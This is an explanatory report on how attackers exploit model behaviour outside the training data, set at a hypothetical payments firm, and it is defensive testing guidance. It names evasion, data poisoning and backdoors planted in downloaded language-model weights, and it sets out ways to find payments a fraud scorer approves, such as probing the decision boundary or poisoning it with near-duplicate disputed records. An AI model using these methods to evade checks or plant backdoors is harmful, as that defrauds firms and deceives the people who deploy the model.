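# How attackers exploit what AI models do outside their training data, and how to reduce the risk

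## What extrapolation is, and who can exploit it

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm runs the function on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, usually many thousands of times. The examples come from some source, such as a year of card payments or a large scrape of the web. The training distribution is the range of inputs this source yields and how often it yields each kind. Extrapolation is the model's behaviour on inputs unlike those in its training data. An out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, input is one that the training distribution would rarely or never produce.

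Models of this kind return an output for any input in the right format, even one unlike their training data. This makes extrapolation a security problem. Attackers who choose the inputs can look for unfamiliar ones that produce outputs that benefit them, and those who supply some of the training data can try to control what the model outputs on such inputs.

A hypothetical payments firm runs two models. The first is a fraud scorer, which takes 30 numbers that describe a payment (such as the amount, the age of the account and the number of payments in the past hour) and returns a score between 0 and 1. The firm blocks payments that score high. It trained the scorer on its own past payments, labelling as fraud the ones that customers later disputed. The second model is a support assistant that answers customers in writing. To build it, the firm downloaded a language model whose weights another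 company had published, then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller, specialised dataset) using customer-service conversations bought from a data vendor.

### Why a low training error leaves the rest open

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write the standard procedure down as follows. A training pipeline starts with a class of possible functions and with examples from a training distribution P. It picks a function f for which the risk is low, where

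risk of f = the average of loss(f(x), y) over examples (x, y) from P,

and the loss measures how wrong the output f(x) is when the right answer is y. Engineers then check f on held-out examples, which played no part in training but come from the same P.

The average weights each input by how often P produces it. An input that P never produces has a weight of zero, so the value of f there affects neither training nor the held-out test. Suppose the training data consist of three inputs, 0, 1 and 2, and the right answer always equals the input. The function f(x) = x fits perfectly. So does g(x) = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), because the added term is zero at all three points. But at x = 10, f returns 10 and g returns 730.

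D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline underspecified when it could return many functions that do equally well on held-out data, and they show that the choice among those functions can matter a great deal. One example is a textbook epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average length of an infection D. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 per day with ten-day infections and a β of 0.7 with two-day infections both give growth of 0.2 per day. The two curves start out the same, but the model's equations put the peak at about 30% of the population infected in the first case and under 5% in the second. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulations, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, and the value of D at which the fitting procedure started determined the forecast.

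The simulation is a clean case because its data came from the model. The genetic example is messier but more informative. The researchers built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from British medical data, each using a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. All the predictors did about equally well on held-out British patients, but their results varied much more on patients whom the study classed as non-British. A predictor's rank on the British data was only weakly correlated with its rank on the non-British data (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

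In general, no method can recover the right behaviour far from the training data using that data alone, because the right answer there could be anything. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) therefore calls the problem ill-posed until someone assumes a relationship between the familiar region and the unfamiliar one. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) lists smoothness and a preference for simplicity among the assumptions people commonly make. Strong enough assumptions make it possible to prove guarantees. *Into the danger zone* (2026) does this for very smooth functions, and its guarantees depend only on the region test inputs may come from, not on how often each input comes up. This is useful against an attacker, who controls how often each input comes up. However, the guarantees may not hold for fraud detection, because nobody has reason to think that fraud is a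 very smooth function of 30 payment fields.

A trained network contains assumptions of this sort whether or not its builders chose them. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) points out that training need not constrain the output at all outside the training region, and that in some networks the output grows without limit. The output also comes with no warning. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), a network built from straight-line pieces performs the same operation on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones, so its answers look just as fluent.

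### Three meanings of "outside the data"

So far this report has relied on the phrase "unlike the training data" without defining it precisely. The literature has at least three definitions, and an input can meet one but not another.

The geometric definition uses the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, using non-negative weights that sum to 1. For points on a line, the hull is the segment from the smallest to the largest. For points on a page, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Predictions for points inside the hull count as interpolation, and predictions for points outside it count as extrapolation. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* distinguishes a further case, in which the new point lies outside the flat space that the training points span. An example is a payment with a one in the field "sent by a business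 account" when every past payment at the firm has a zero there. The training data contain no information about the direction in which the new payment differs.

A statistical definition is based on density. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) treats interpolation as prediction in regions where the training distribution supplies enough data. This can classify an input differently from the hull definition. If the firm has seen many payments under $1,000 and a few above $1 million, a payment of $400,000 may be inside the hull but in a region with almost no data. The definition of an out-of-distribution input given at the start is also based on density.

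The third meaning concerns intended use. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, describes an insurer's model that sorts people into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. If the model is given the records of someone who is merely nearsighted, it must still choose one of the three. Papernot notes that this would happen even if the model had learned the training distribution perfectly. This boundary can't be measured from the data, so somebody at the insurer, or at the payments firm, has to write down what the model is for.

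### Why the convex hull is little use to a defender

The hull has the advantage of giving a yes-or-no answer, but Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that for data with more than about 100 dimensions the answer is practically always "outside", even for ordinary inputs that the model handles well.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) gives a two-dimensional example in which nearly all of a distribution's probability lies on the edge of a circle and a small remainder, ε, lies inside. The convex hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners. It therefore covers at most ε of the probability, and the next point will almost certainly fall outside it, however large the sample. Data rarely look like this in two dimensions but often do in high dimensions,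 because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional solid lies close to its surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) observed.

How large a sample would the hull need to catch up? For data that follow a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution in d dimensions, Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018), in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*, put the threshold at about e^(d/2) points. Well below it the hull captures almost none of the distribution, and well above it almost all. At d = 100 the threshold is around 5 × 10^21 examples. (The theorem describes what happens as d grows, so the figure is a guide to the order of magnitude.)

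Balestriero and colleagues quote a lower threshold, 2^(d/2)/d, for points spread evenly through a ball, or about 10^13 at d = 100. This seems to be a mistake, because Bonnet and colleagues prove that the hull fills the ball only at roughly d^(d/2) points, which is 10^100 at d = 100. The smaller number is probably the threshold at which at least one point in the sample first falls inside the hull of the rest. The larger threshold strengthens the argument.

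Experiments on real images are consistent with this. A trained image network represented each picture as 512 numbers. Balestriero and colleagues kept a few of these numbers, chosen at random, and measured the share of ImageNet test pictures that fell inside the hull of a million training pictures. The share was 90% with 10 numbers and 1% with 30.

One objection is that images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so their true dimension is low. Balestriero and colleagues reply that new points can fall outside the hull even if the data follow a one-dimensional curve, because a curve that winds through many dimensions has a hull of many dimensions. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, answered by unwinding the curve with an autoencoder, a network that squeezes data through a narrow layer and then reconstructs them.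 He trained it on the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of small image classifiers. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and in that compressed space almost all test images lay inside the hull.

Bonnasse-Gahot then compared error rates inside and outside the hull, which he could do because, with 16 numbers in the narrow layer, about half of the test images fell on each side. Distance to the nearest training example predicted errors much better than hull membership did. Images inside the hull but far from any example were more likely to be misclassified, and images just outside it but close to an example were usually classified correctly. These were small networks tested on handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs, and in one combination of network and dataset some distance measures broke the pattern. The test images were also ordinary ones, not chosen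 to fool the classifier. Still, Bonnasse-Gahot agrees with Balestriero and colleagues that being inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to whether the model is right, which is what a defender needs to know.

For the payments firm, the hull test fails in two opposite ways, flagging too much for the support assistant and too little for the fraud scorer. The support assistant represents text with thousands of numbers, so the test would flag practically every customer. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) reports the same problem in materials science, and adds that the test takes too much computation to be practical in high dimensions. The fraud scorer has only 30 inputs, for which the Gaussian formula gives a threshold near 3 million payments. A large firm has more than that, so most new payments might well pass. But suppose the records include one enormous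 transfer from an old corporate account and one tiny purchase from an account opened that morning. A large transfer from a fairly new account lies on the line between them, so the test would let it through even though it is quite possibly unlike anything the firm has seen, and a fraudster could exploit that. Engineers do use the hull as a boundary when they optimise over learned models. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes this practice but also warns that the hull may be too strict in high dimensions. Density and distance are better starting points, alongside a written statement of intended use.

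### Three attackers

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that much of the research on fooling models never specified who would want to fool them or what those attackers could do. They recommend stating a threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. They also want it to include who moves first and whether the game repeats. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge.

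Three kinds of attack recur. In evasion, the attacker chooses inputs that the model handles wrongly, without changing the model itself. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training data to change what the model learns. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain cue, called the trigger. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data or by changing the weights directly. In an inductive backdoor, neither the trigger nor the behaviour appears in the training data.

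| Attacker | Access needed | Goal | What differs from an accidental failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks inputs, knowing how the model extrapolates (evasion) | Can submit inputs and see some result, even just "approved" or "declined" | A particular wrong answer, such as a low fraud score | Searches for the worst input and sends it again and again |
| Shapes extrapolation through training data (poisoning, sometimes a backdoor) | Can add or alter some training records; need not see the finished model | Wrong answers on inputs that the attacker will use later | The bad records all push the same way, where honest errors scatter |
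| Supplies the weights (usually a backdoor) | Controls the training, or the file that the defender downloads | Normal behaviour until the trigger appears | Can run the buyer's likely tests beforehand and keep the fault clear of them |

At the payments firm, the first attacker could be anyone with a card. The second could be the data vendor, someone who sells conversations to the vendor, or a fraudster who makes odd-looking payments between his own accounts and never disputes them, so that they appear as legitimate in next year's training set. The third could be the company that published the language model, or anyone able to tamper with the file on its way to the firm.

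The last column of the table is why we can learn so little from ordinary accuracy figures here. Imagine that the scorer wrongly approves one in 10,000 fraudulent payments of some unusual type. If such payments arrive by chance, the firm loses money on one in 10,000, but a fraudster who finds the one that works will send only that one until the firm notices. The input need not look peculiar. Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, and an honest customer might send the same 30 numbers.

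D'Amour and colleagues showed theoretically, in a simplified model of very wide networks, that for any one trained network they could compute a small, fixed shift of the inputs that tripled its error. The same shift barely affected a second network that differed only in its random starting weights and performed equally well on normal data. Papernot gives reasons to doubt that keeping the weights secret is a good defence. Attackers can query a hidden model, train a substitute on its outputs and search the substitute for inputs that cause errors. Those inputs often cause errors in the original too, because real models share many of their errors.

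It also matters who moves first. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a defender who moves second has a large advantage, since a fixed attack produces a fixed kind of input, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. When a firm deploys a model, it moves first, because it has committed to its weights and the fraudster adapts to them. With purchased data and downloaded weights, the firm moves second, because the attacker had to commit before delivery and the firm can inspect or alter what it received. It should do so before fine-tuning and before launch, while it still has the advantage.

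### The defender's steps in order

1. Write down a threat model and an intended use for each model: who can send inputs, who touched the training data, who made the weights, what a wrong answer would earn them, and which inputs the model should never have to answer.
2. Work out from the model's design how its output behaves as inputs move away from the data.
3. Attack the fraud scorer with unfamiliar inputs, searching for the worst result and ignoring the average.
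4. Find the kinds of request at which the assistant's safety training stops working.
5. Examine the purchased conversations and the downloaded weights for planted behaviour, including behaviour on subjects that the conversations never mention.
6. Fine-tune, and compare the assistant before and after on subjects far from customer service.
7. Add components that decline unfamiliar inputs, and put hard limits on outputs.
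8. Attack the finished system again, this time assuming that the attacker knows about every defence in it, and decide how much the results prove.

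## Working out how a model behaves far from its training data

Anyone who knows a model's architecture can predict a good deal about how it extrapolates before testing it. The theory is most complete for networks made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the payments firm's fraud scorer is such a network. What happens to the score if we start from a real payment and move its 30 numbers steadily in one direction, for example so that the amount rises by $1,000 with each step?

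### Why the output ends in a straight line

The sum inside each first-layer unit changes by the same amount with every step, so it crosses zero at most once. After the last crossing, each first-layer unit either always outputs zero or has an output that changes at a steady rate. The sums in the second layer then change at a steady rate too, and the same argument applies to each later layer. Beyond some distance, no unit switches on or off again, and the network's output is a straight-line function of the number of steps. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove this for straight lines that start at the origin (where every input is zero). Their proof also covers networks with convolutions, skip connections and pooling, which are standard parts of image classifiers.

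This argument doesn't establish how far from the training data the straight part begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that it often begins close to the data. They proved that in a two-layer ReLU network the slope along a ray approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/t at distance t. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in very small steps on squared error. But they also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths, and straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range always accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the output.

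A straight-line prediction is correct only if the true function is also a straight line. The ReLU networks in these experiments failed to extend quadratic, cosine and square-root functions beyond the training data. They could extend a linear function only if the training data surrounded the origin in every direction. When Xu and colleagues kept some inputs positive, or fixed one of them at a constant value, the errors grew much larger. Raw payment data have both problems, because amounts and account ages are never negative, and some fields may have had the same value in every past payment. Subtracting each field's average may fix the first problem but can't fix the second.

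The type of unit also affects extrapolation. Networks of tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1, extrapolated well when the true function was a tanh but badly on other functions.

The straight-line rule has an exception near the origin. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) shows that when all the training data lie very far from the origin in one direction, a two-layer ReLU network's output near zero follows a quadratic curve. The result is theoretical and assumes infinite width. Still, if a firm trained a scorer only on large corporate transfers, a tiny card payment would also be far from its training data, and the straight-line rule might not describe the scorer's output.

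### Why confidence rises with distance

A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The model's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. With two classes it equals 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin between the two scores. (A fraud scorer with a single output between 0 and 1 normally uses the same formula, with a raw fraud score in place of m.)

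Once both scores change linearly, so does the margin between them. If the margin is 0.5t after t steps, the model's confidence is 73% at t = 2, 99.3% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 20.

Hein and colleagues proved that along almost every ray, the network's confidence eventually exceeds any level below 100%. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes in any linear piece of the network. They call this condition very weak, since a normally trained network would hardly ever produce an exact tie. Far enough out, the winning class is the one whose score rises fastest in the chosen direction, and the network learned that slope by fitting payments somewhere else. A fraudster therefore wants a direction in which the raw fraud score falls. If he can keep moving his payment that way, the scorer's confidence that it is legitimate will approach 100%.

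Two common remedies for overconfidence don't solve this. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by a constant. With a constant of 10, the model in the example still reaches 99.995% confidence, but at t = 200 instead of t = 20. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because the model's confidence is high here.

The problem comes from the architecture, and other architectures avoid it. In a radial basis function network, each training example adds a bump to the class scores that shrinks as e^(−γr²) at distance r. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so the classes are rated about equally likely. Hein and colleagues give a formula for the distance needed. With two classes, γ = 1 and a total difference of 10 between the two classes' peak bump heights, both probabilities are within one percentage point of 50% once the nearest training example is 2.5 units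 away. They call getting a similar guarantee for neural networks an important open problem, although they did lower confidence on unfamiliar images by changing the training.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded. Most payment fields have limits too, such as the largest transfer the bank accepts. If the slope is steep enough, the score will still become extreme before the input reaches its limit. The firm can measure this slope.

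### What layer normalisation changes

Many modern networks include layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a layer's numbers from each number and divides by their standard deviation. If every number in the layer becomes 1,000 times larger, the result stays the same. It seems plausible that this would stop the output from growing, and Ziomek and colleagues proved a version of that using the neural tangent kernel.

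The kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. For each input, we can list how fast the output changes as each weight changes. Multiplying the lists for inputs x and x′ entry by entry and adding up the products gives the kernel value Θ(x, x′). If a small training step on x′ raises the output there, the output at x changes in proportion to Θ(x, x′).

In an ordinary network the kernel changes during training. In the limit of infinite width it stays fixed, which makes the trained network easy to describe. After training to convergence on squared error, its output, averaged over random starting weights, is

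f(x) = α₁Θ(x, x₁) + … + αₙΘ(x, xₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs and the α's are whatever numbers make f match all the training labels. The behaviour of f far from the data therefore depends on what Θ(x, xᵢ) does as x moves away.

Without layer normalisation, kernel values in a ReLU network grow in proportion to the size of x. Ziomek and colleagues show that some finite training sets prevent the terms in the sum from cancelling, so the expected output has no upper limit. In their construction, the dot product of any two training inputs is positive. Raw payment data will usually meet this condition because the fields are never negative.

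If a network has layer normalisation anywhere, Θ(x, x) can't exceed some constant C, however large x is. The output is then bounded for every training set, and the bound takes a few lines to derive.

Any kernel is a dot product of feature vectors, so write Θ(x, x′) = ψ(x)·ψ(x′). Then f(x) = ψ(x)·g, where g = α₁ψ(x₁) + … + αₙψ(xₙ). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths:

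|f(x)| ≤ ‖ψ(x)‖ · ‖g‖.

The length of ψ(x) is √Θ(x, x), which is at most √C. For the length of g, let K be the n × n table of kernel values between training inputs, and let y be the list of labels. Matching the labels means that Kα = y, so ‖g‖² = αᵀKα = yᵀK⁻¹y. This is at most ‖y‖²/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K, and ‖y‖² is at most n times the square of the largest label. Putting these together gives

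|f(x)| ≤ √(C·n/λ_min) · max|y|.

The second version of Ziomek and colleagues' paper gives a different bound, n·√(C·max|y|/λ_min), which can't be right in general. Doubling every label doubles every prediction but raises this bound by a factor of only √2, so predictions will exceed it if the labels are large enough. One error is in the step that bounds the length of y, where the proof has √(n·max|y|) instead of √n·max|y|. The main conclusion, that the output is bounded, still holds after the correction.

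Even when corrected, the bound can be too loose to rule out near-certainty in a wrong answer. With C = 1, n = 100, λ_min = 0.01 and labels no larger than 1, the corrected bound is 100 and the printed one is 1,000. The corrected bound therefore still allows outputs a hundred times larger than any label. If the output is a margin, a value of 10 already gives 99.995% confidence.

The experiments are more encouraging. Ziomek and colleagues trained small networks on one-dimensional curves. Beyond the edge of the data, networks without layer normalisation continued the local trend, while those with it soon levelled off. In a more realistic test, they trained networks to predict a measure of structural similarity on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms, then tested them on larger proteins. The networks with layer normalisation reached an R² of 0.50 (1 would be perfect), against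 0.31 for those without. On proteins similar to the training data, both scored about 0.6.

The test also included XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. A decision tree's output stays constant outside the range of its training data, so XGBoost's predictions are bounded too, but they were still wrong on the large proteins, where it scored only 0.27. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that a stable extrapolation isn't necessarily correct, and that continuing the trend would be better on some datasets.

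### How attackers can get around the bound

Since λ_min is in the denominator, an attacker who supplies training data can loosen the bound by adding near-duplicate inputs, which make λ_min small. Suppose two poisoned inputs each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and ρ with each other. The eigenvalues of their 2 × 2 table are 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. Adding the rest of the training set cannot raise the smallest eigenvalue, so λ_min for the whole set is at most 1 − ρ. If ρ is 0.9999 and the attacker adds the pair to the 100 clean examples above, the bound rises from 100 to at least 1,010.

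The output can stay small even when the bound is looser. Near-duplicates with the same label barely change the fitted function, but if their labels are opposite, the function has to change steeply between them and the vector g becomes long. For a pair with labels of 1 and −1 and nothing else in the training set, g has length √(2/(1 − ρ)), or 141 when ρ is 0.9999. A fraudster could create such a pair by making two almost identical payments and disputing only one. They would still need to find an input where the long g produces a large output, and there may not be one within the limits of the payment fields. Before each retraining, the firm should search for near-identical records with conflicting labels.

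An attacker who supplies the weights doesn't need poisoned data. Ziomek and colleagues' Proposition 3.4 shows that networks with layer normalisation can fit the training data perfectly and still have outputs above any chosen level. The construction puts very large constants into the layer, so that the standard deviation hardly depends on the input and the normalisation has almost no effect over the relevant range. Each such network's outputs are still bounded, but the supplier can make the bound as high as he likes. Layer normalisation in a downloaded model is therefore no evidence that its outputs are well behaved. The theorem limits what training from random starting weights can do, and the buyer has only the supplier's word that the model was trained that way.

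Even for a model that the firm trains itself, the theorem does not closely match practice. It describes an average over random starting weights, in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error. A fraudster attacks one network, and firms usually train fraud scorers on cross-entropy instead, a loss that penalises giving the right class a low probability.

### Drift towards a constant answer

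Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that, for many unfamiliar inputs, a model's outputs approach a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. The dangers described so far come from the opposite behavior, in which the outputs or the model's confidence grow.

The constant is roughly the single output that would give the lowest average loss on the training labels if the input were ignored. This is the average label under squared error, and the frequency of each class in the training data under cross-entropy. If a tenth of the training pictures are cars, the network drifts towards giving "car" a probability of 10%.

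Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with shifts such as blurred photographs, drawings in place of photographs, and skin images from another country. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The classifier scored 0.5 if it did no better than chance and 1 if it could always tell them apart. As this score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the constant under all three loss functions tested.

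Inside the networks, the features (the numbers in a hidden layer) of unfamiliar inputs shrank in the later layers. The weights in a trained layer respond mainly to the few directions that mattered in training, and the features of an unfamiliar input tend to lie outside them, so each layer passes on less of the input. The output is then determined mostly by the biases, which don't depend on the input. In trained networks, the biases alone give an output close to the best constant. Networks with layer normalisation showed similar trends.

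The evidence is much better for images than for text. Kang and colleagues tested one text model, DistilBERT (a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models), on Amazon reviews from new users. To strengthen the shift, they kept only the misclassified reviews. Models tend to be less confident on inputs they get wrong, so this selection could produce some of the drift by itself.

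They also report two cases in which predictions did not drift towards the constant. Handwritten digits altered to fool the network produced larger features than normal digits, and predictions further from the constant. The same happened when they added speckled noise to photographs in an age-prediction task. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, and they suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. When they blurred the photographs instead, the predictions drifted towards the constant as usual.

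### When confidence grows and when it fades

The findings of Hein and colleagues and Kang and colleagues are compatible because the two groups changed their inputs in different ways. Hein and colleagues' high-confidence theorem covers inputs scaled up without limit in one direction, where the features eventually grow in proportion to the input. Kang and colleagues changed the pattern in a picture but kept the pixel values in the same range. Blurring a picture, for example, removes the details that the later layers respond to, so the features shrink.

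The number of inputs a model takes also matters. Ziomek and colleagues point out that in very high dimensions, most pairs of training points are nearly at right angles, so training sets rarely meet the condition under which they proved unlimited growth. The kernel is also roughly constant over a large region around the origin, which fits the drift that Kang and colleagues saw. So a defender should expect drift, on average, from a model with thousands of inputs in a fixed range, and growth from a model with a few inputs that can become very large. The fraud scorer is closer to the second kind, unless the firm caps or rescales its fields first.

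The qualifier "on average" is important here. The altered digits probably had larger features because the search that produced them was designed to find inputs that changed the output, and an attacker would search in the same way.

For the fraud scorer, drift toward a constant answer is no safer than growth. If 1% of the training payments were fraudulent, the best constant answer is a score of 0.01, which is low enough for the firm to approve the payment. A fraudster then only needs a payment strange enough to make the features shrink, and doesn't have to find a special direction.

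### Making the constant answer the cautious one

Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the training objective so that the constant answer is a safe action. In their main example, a model can name which of ten kinds of object is in a picture, or abstain. It gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network to predict the reward of each option and took the option with the highest prediction. Always naming the same kind of object, whatever the picture, would be right a tenth of the time, for an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. Abstaining gives 0, so a network whose predictions drift towards these averages also drifts towards abstaining.

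On four image datasets, the reward-predicting network abstained more often as the pictures became less familiar, while a standard classifier almost never abstained. The two earned about the same reward on familiar pictures, but the reward-predicting network pulled further ahead as the pictures became less familiar. Kang and colleagues don't claim that it is the best method of its kind.

The idea needs more care in fraud detection, because nearly all payments are legitimate. Say that 1% of payments are fraudulent, and that approving a legitimate payment scores 1, approving a fraudulent one scores −L, and sending a payment to a human reviewer scores 0. If the model has no information about a payment, approving it scores 0.99 − 0.01L on average, which is worse than sending it to a reviewer only if L is more than 99. With L = 50, the constant answer is still to approve, so the new objective makes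 no difference.

In general, the firm must prefer reviewing a payment of exactly average risk to approving it. The model then approves a payment only when something about it suggests that it is safer than average. With L = 200, the model approves payments whose probability of fraud is below about 0.5%. This should work if most customers' payments are clearly safer than average, but the firm has to pay for the extra reviews. The rule also doesn't help with inputs like the altered digits, for which the model's outputs moved away from the constant.

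### Measuring it

The theory narrows down what the firm has to look for. The following procedure requires access to the model's internal numbers, which the firm has for both of its models.

1. Write down the type of unit, the position of any layer normalisation, the loss function, and any capping or rescaling of inputs. Calculate the best constant answer from the training labels, and note which action it leads to.
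2. Choose a few dozen starting points from real data, including some fraudulent payments that the model catches.
3. Choose directions. Start with each field that a customer can control, one at a time, then try combinations of them and some random directions. Include moves towards the origin, because of Kim's result, and moves in fields that never varied in training.
4. Move outwards in steps of one standard deviation of the training data, as far as the system will accept. Change the raw payment, so that the test includes the capping and rescaling.
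5. At each step record the raw output, the confidence, the final decision and the length of the feature vector in the last few layers. Divide each length by its average on ordinary held-out data.
6. Fit a straight line to the raw outputs in the outer half of each path. If the fit is nearly perfect, use the slope to predict where the decision will change, and test the model there.
7. Repeat with several copies of the model trained from different random starting weights.

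Suppose the scorer catches a fraudulent payment with a score of 0.9, or a raw score of 2.2, and each step up in one field lowers the raw score by 0.5. The raw score reaches zero, which is a score of 0.5, between the fourth and fifth steps. The score is 0.06 after ten steps and 0.0004 after twenty. If the scorer were instead drifting towards its constant answer, the score would level off near 0.01. The payment is approved in both cases, but a limit on the field would stop the steady fall, while a different training objective could help with the drift.

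| Readings along a path | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output changes at a constant rate; features grow | The path has reached its final linear piece | Find out which fields lead to approval, and how soon |
| Raw output levels off away from the constant answer | Layer normalisation, units that level off, or capping of inputs | Check which decision the plateau gives |
| Output approaches the constant answer; features shrink | Drift of the kind that Kang and colleagues describe | Check that the constant answer leads to a cautious action |
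| Features grow although the inputs stay in their normal range | The change resembles something that the model uses, as speckle may resemble wrinkles | Search this area for worse inputs |
| Retrained copies disagree | The training data do not settle the output there | Treat any answer in this area as unreliable |

Distance has to be defined differently for the support assistant, because it receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and nobody can make such an input ten times larger. A tester can instead move outwards gradually, for example by adding more and more spelling mistakes to real customer questions, or by replacing more and more of the English with a language that is rare in the training data. The classifier that Kang and colleagues used to score unfamiliarity can rank these test sets, but it is known to give a high score to any set that is easy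 to recognise, even one that consists entirely of a familiar type of question.

The theory gives only loose guidance here. Ziomek and colleagues extend their bound to many other architectures, including ones with the attention layers that transformers use, but the network must begin with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation, and the extension still assumes infinite width. Most language models also have layer normalisation or a close variant just before the output. This limits the raw scores for any fixed set of weights, but the limit may be far above the margin of 10 that already means near-certainty. The tester should record feature lengths before this normalisation, because afterwards they are nearly the same for every input.

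For each test set, the tester can record how spread out the assistant's next-token probabilities are and compare those probabilities with the token frequencies in the training data, which are the best prediction for a model that must give the same one for every input. The only text model Kang and colleagues tested sorted reviews into categories, so their results are weak evidence that an assistant will become less confident on strange requests. The firm should also read the replies, since an assistant can assign a probability near 1 to every token in a false sentence.

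## Testing classifiers and game-playing systems with unfamiliar inputs

The straight-line paths in the previous section show how a score changes in directions that the tester picks. An attacker can change many fields at once and use each result to choose the next attempt, so the tester should search in the same way. The aim is to find

the input x in A for which harm(f(x)) is largest,

where f is the model, A is the set of inputs that the attacker could really submit, and harm measures what the attacker gains from the output.

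### How to run the search

The tester first decides what access to assume the attacker has. Someone who has stolen the fraud scorer's weights can calculate, in one pass, how the score responds to a small change in each field. Someone who sees only the score can estimate the same thing by changing one field at a time, which takes 31 queries for 30 fields, including one for the unchanged payment. An ordinary fraudster sees only whether a payment went through. He can still start with one approved payment and one declined payment, test a payment halfway between them, and repeat with the closest approved and declined pair. Ten tests are enough to locate the border between approval and refusal to within a thousandth of the original distance. The firm should record how many queries each search needed, because a fraudster whose payments keep failing will run out of working cards.

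The set A should contain only what this attacker can do. A fraudster chooses the amount and the time of day, but he can't make a new account ten years old. A one-cent payment with a low fraud score doesn't count as a success, since he earns almost nothing from it.

The tester must next choose what to optimise, and unfamiliarity alone is a poor target. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes tests of chess-playing sequence models in which an opponent picks legal moves to draw an illegal reply. One opponent picks the move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. Another picks the legal move that the model rates least likely, which steers the game into unfamiliar positions without aiming at an error. Tests of the fraud scorer need the first kind of target, because the scorer may well decline most strange payments. The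 chess tests also include an opponent that moves at random. A tester should include a random baseline too, because an optimiser that does no better than random inputs isn't working properly.

Finally, the tester checks that the result holds up. If any part of the system is random, a search that tries 100,000 payments and keeps the best one will sometimes keep one that succeeded by luck, so the tester should submit that payment again. The payment should also work when the amount is a few cents higher or the time is a few minutes later. The tester then tries it on copies of the scorer trained from other random starting weights, and on a different kind of model, such as a set of decision trees. If it succeeds there too, a fraudster could have found it by practising on his own model.

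### Fooling images

In an early search of this kind, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced "fooling images", pictures that mean nothing to people but that image classifiers label with near-certainty (*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, 2014). They attacked AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits.

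Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which needs the model's confidence scores but not its weights. The algorithm kept the best image found for each class. It repeatedly picked one of these images, altered it at random and ran the network on the result. The new image replaced the current best for any class in which it scored higher. One version altered pixels separately, which gave images like television static. The other altered a small formula that computed each pixel from its position, which gave regular patterns with stripes and repeated shapes.

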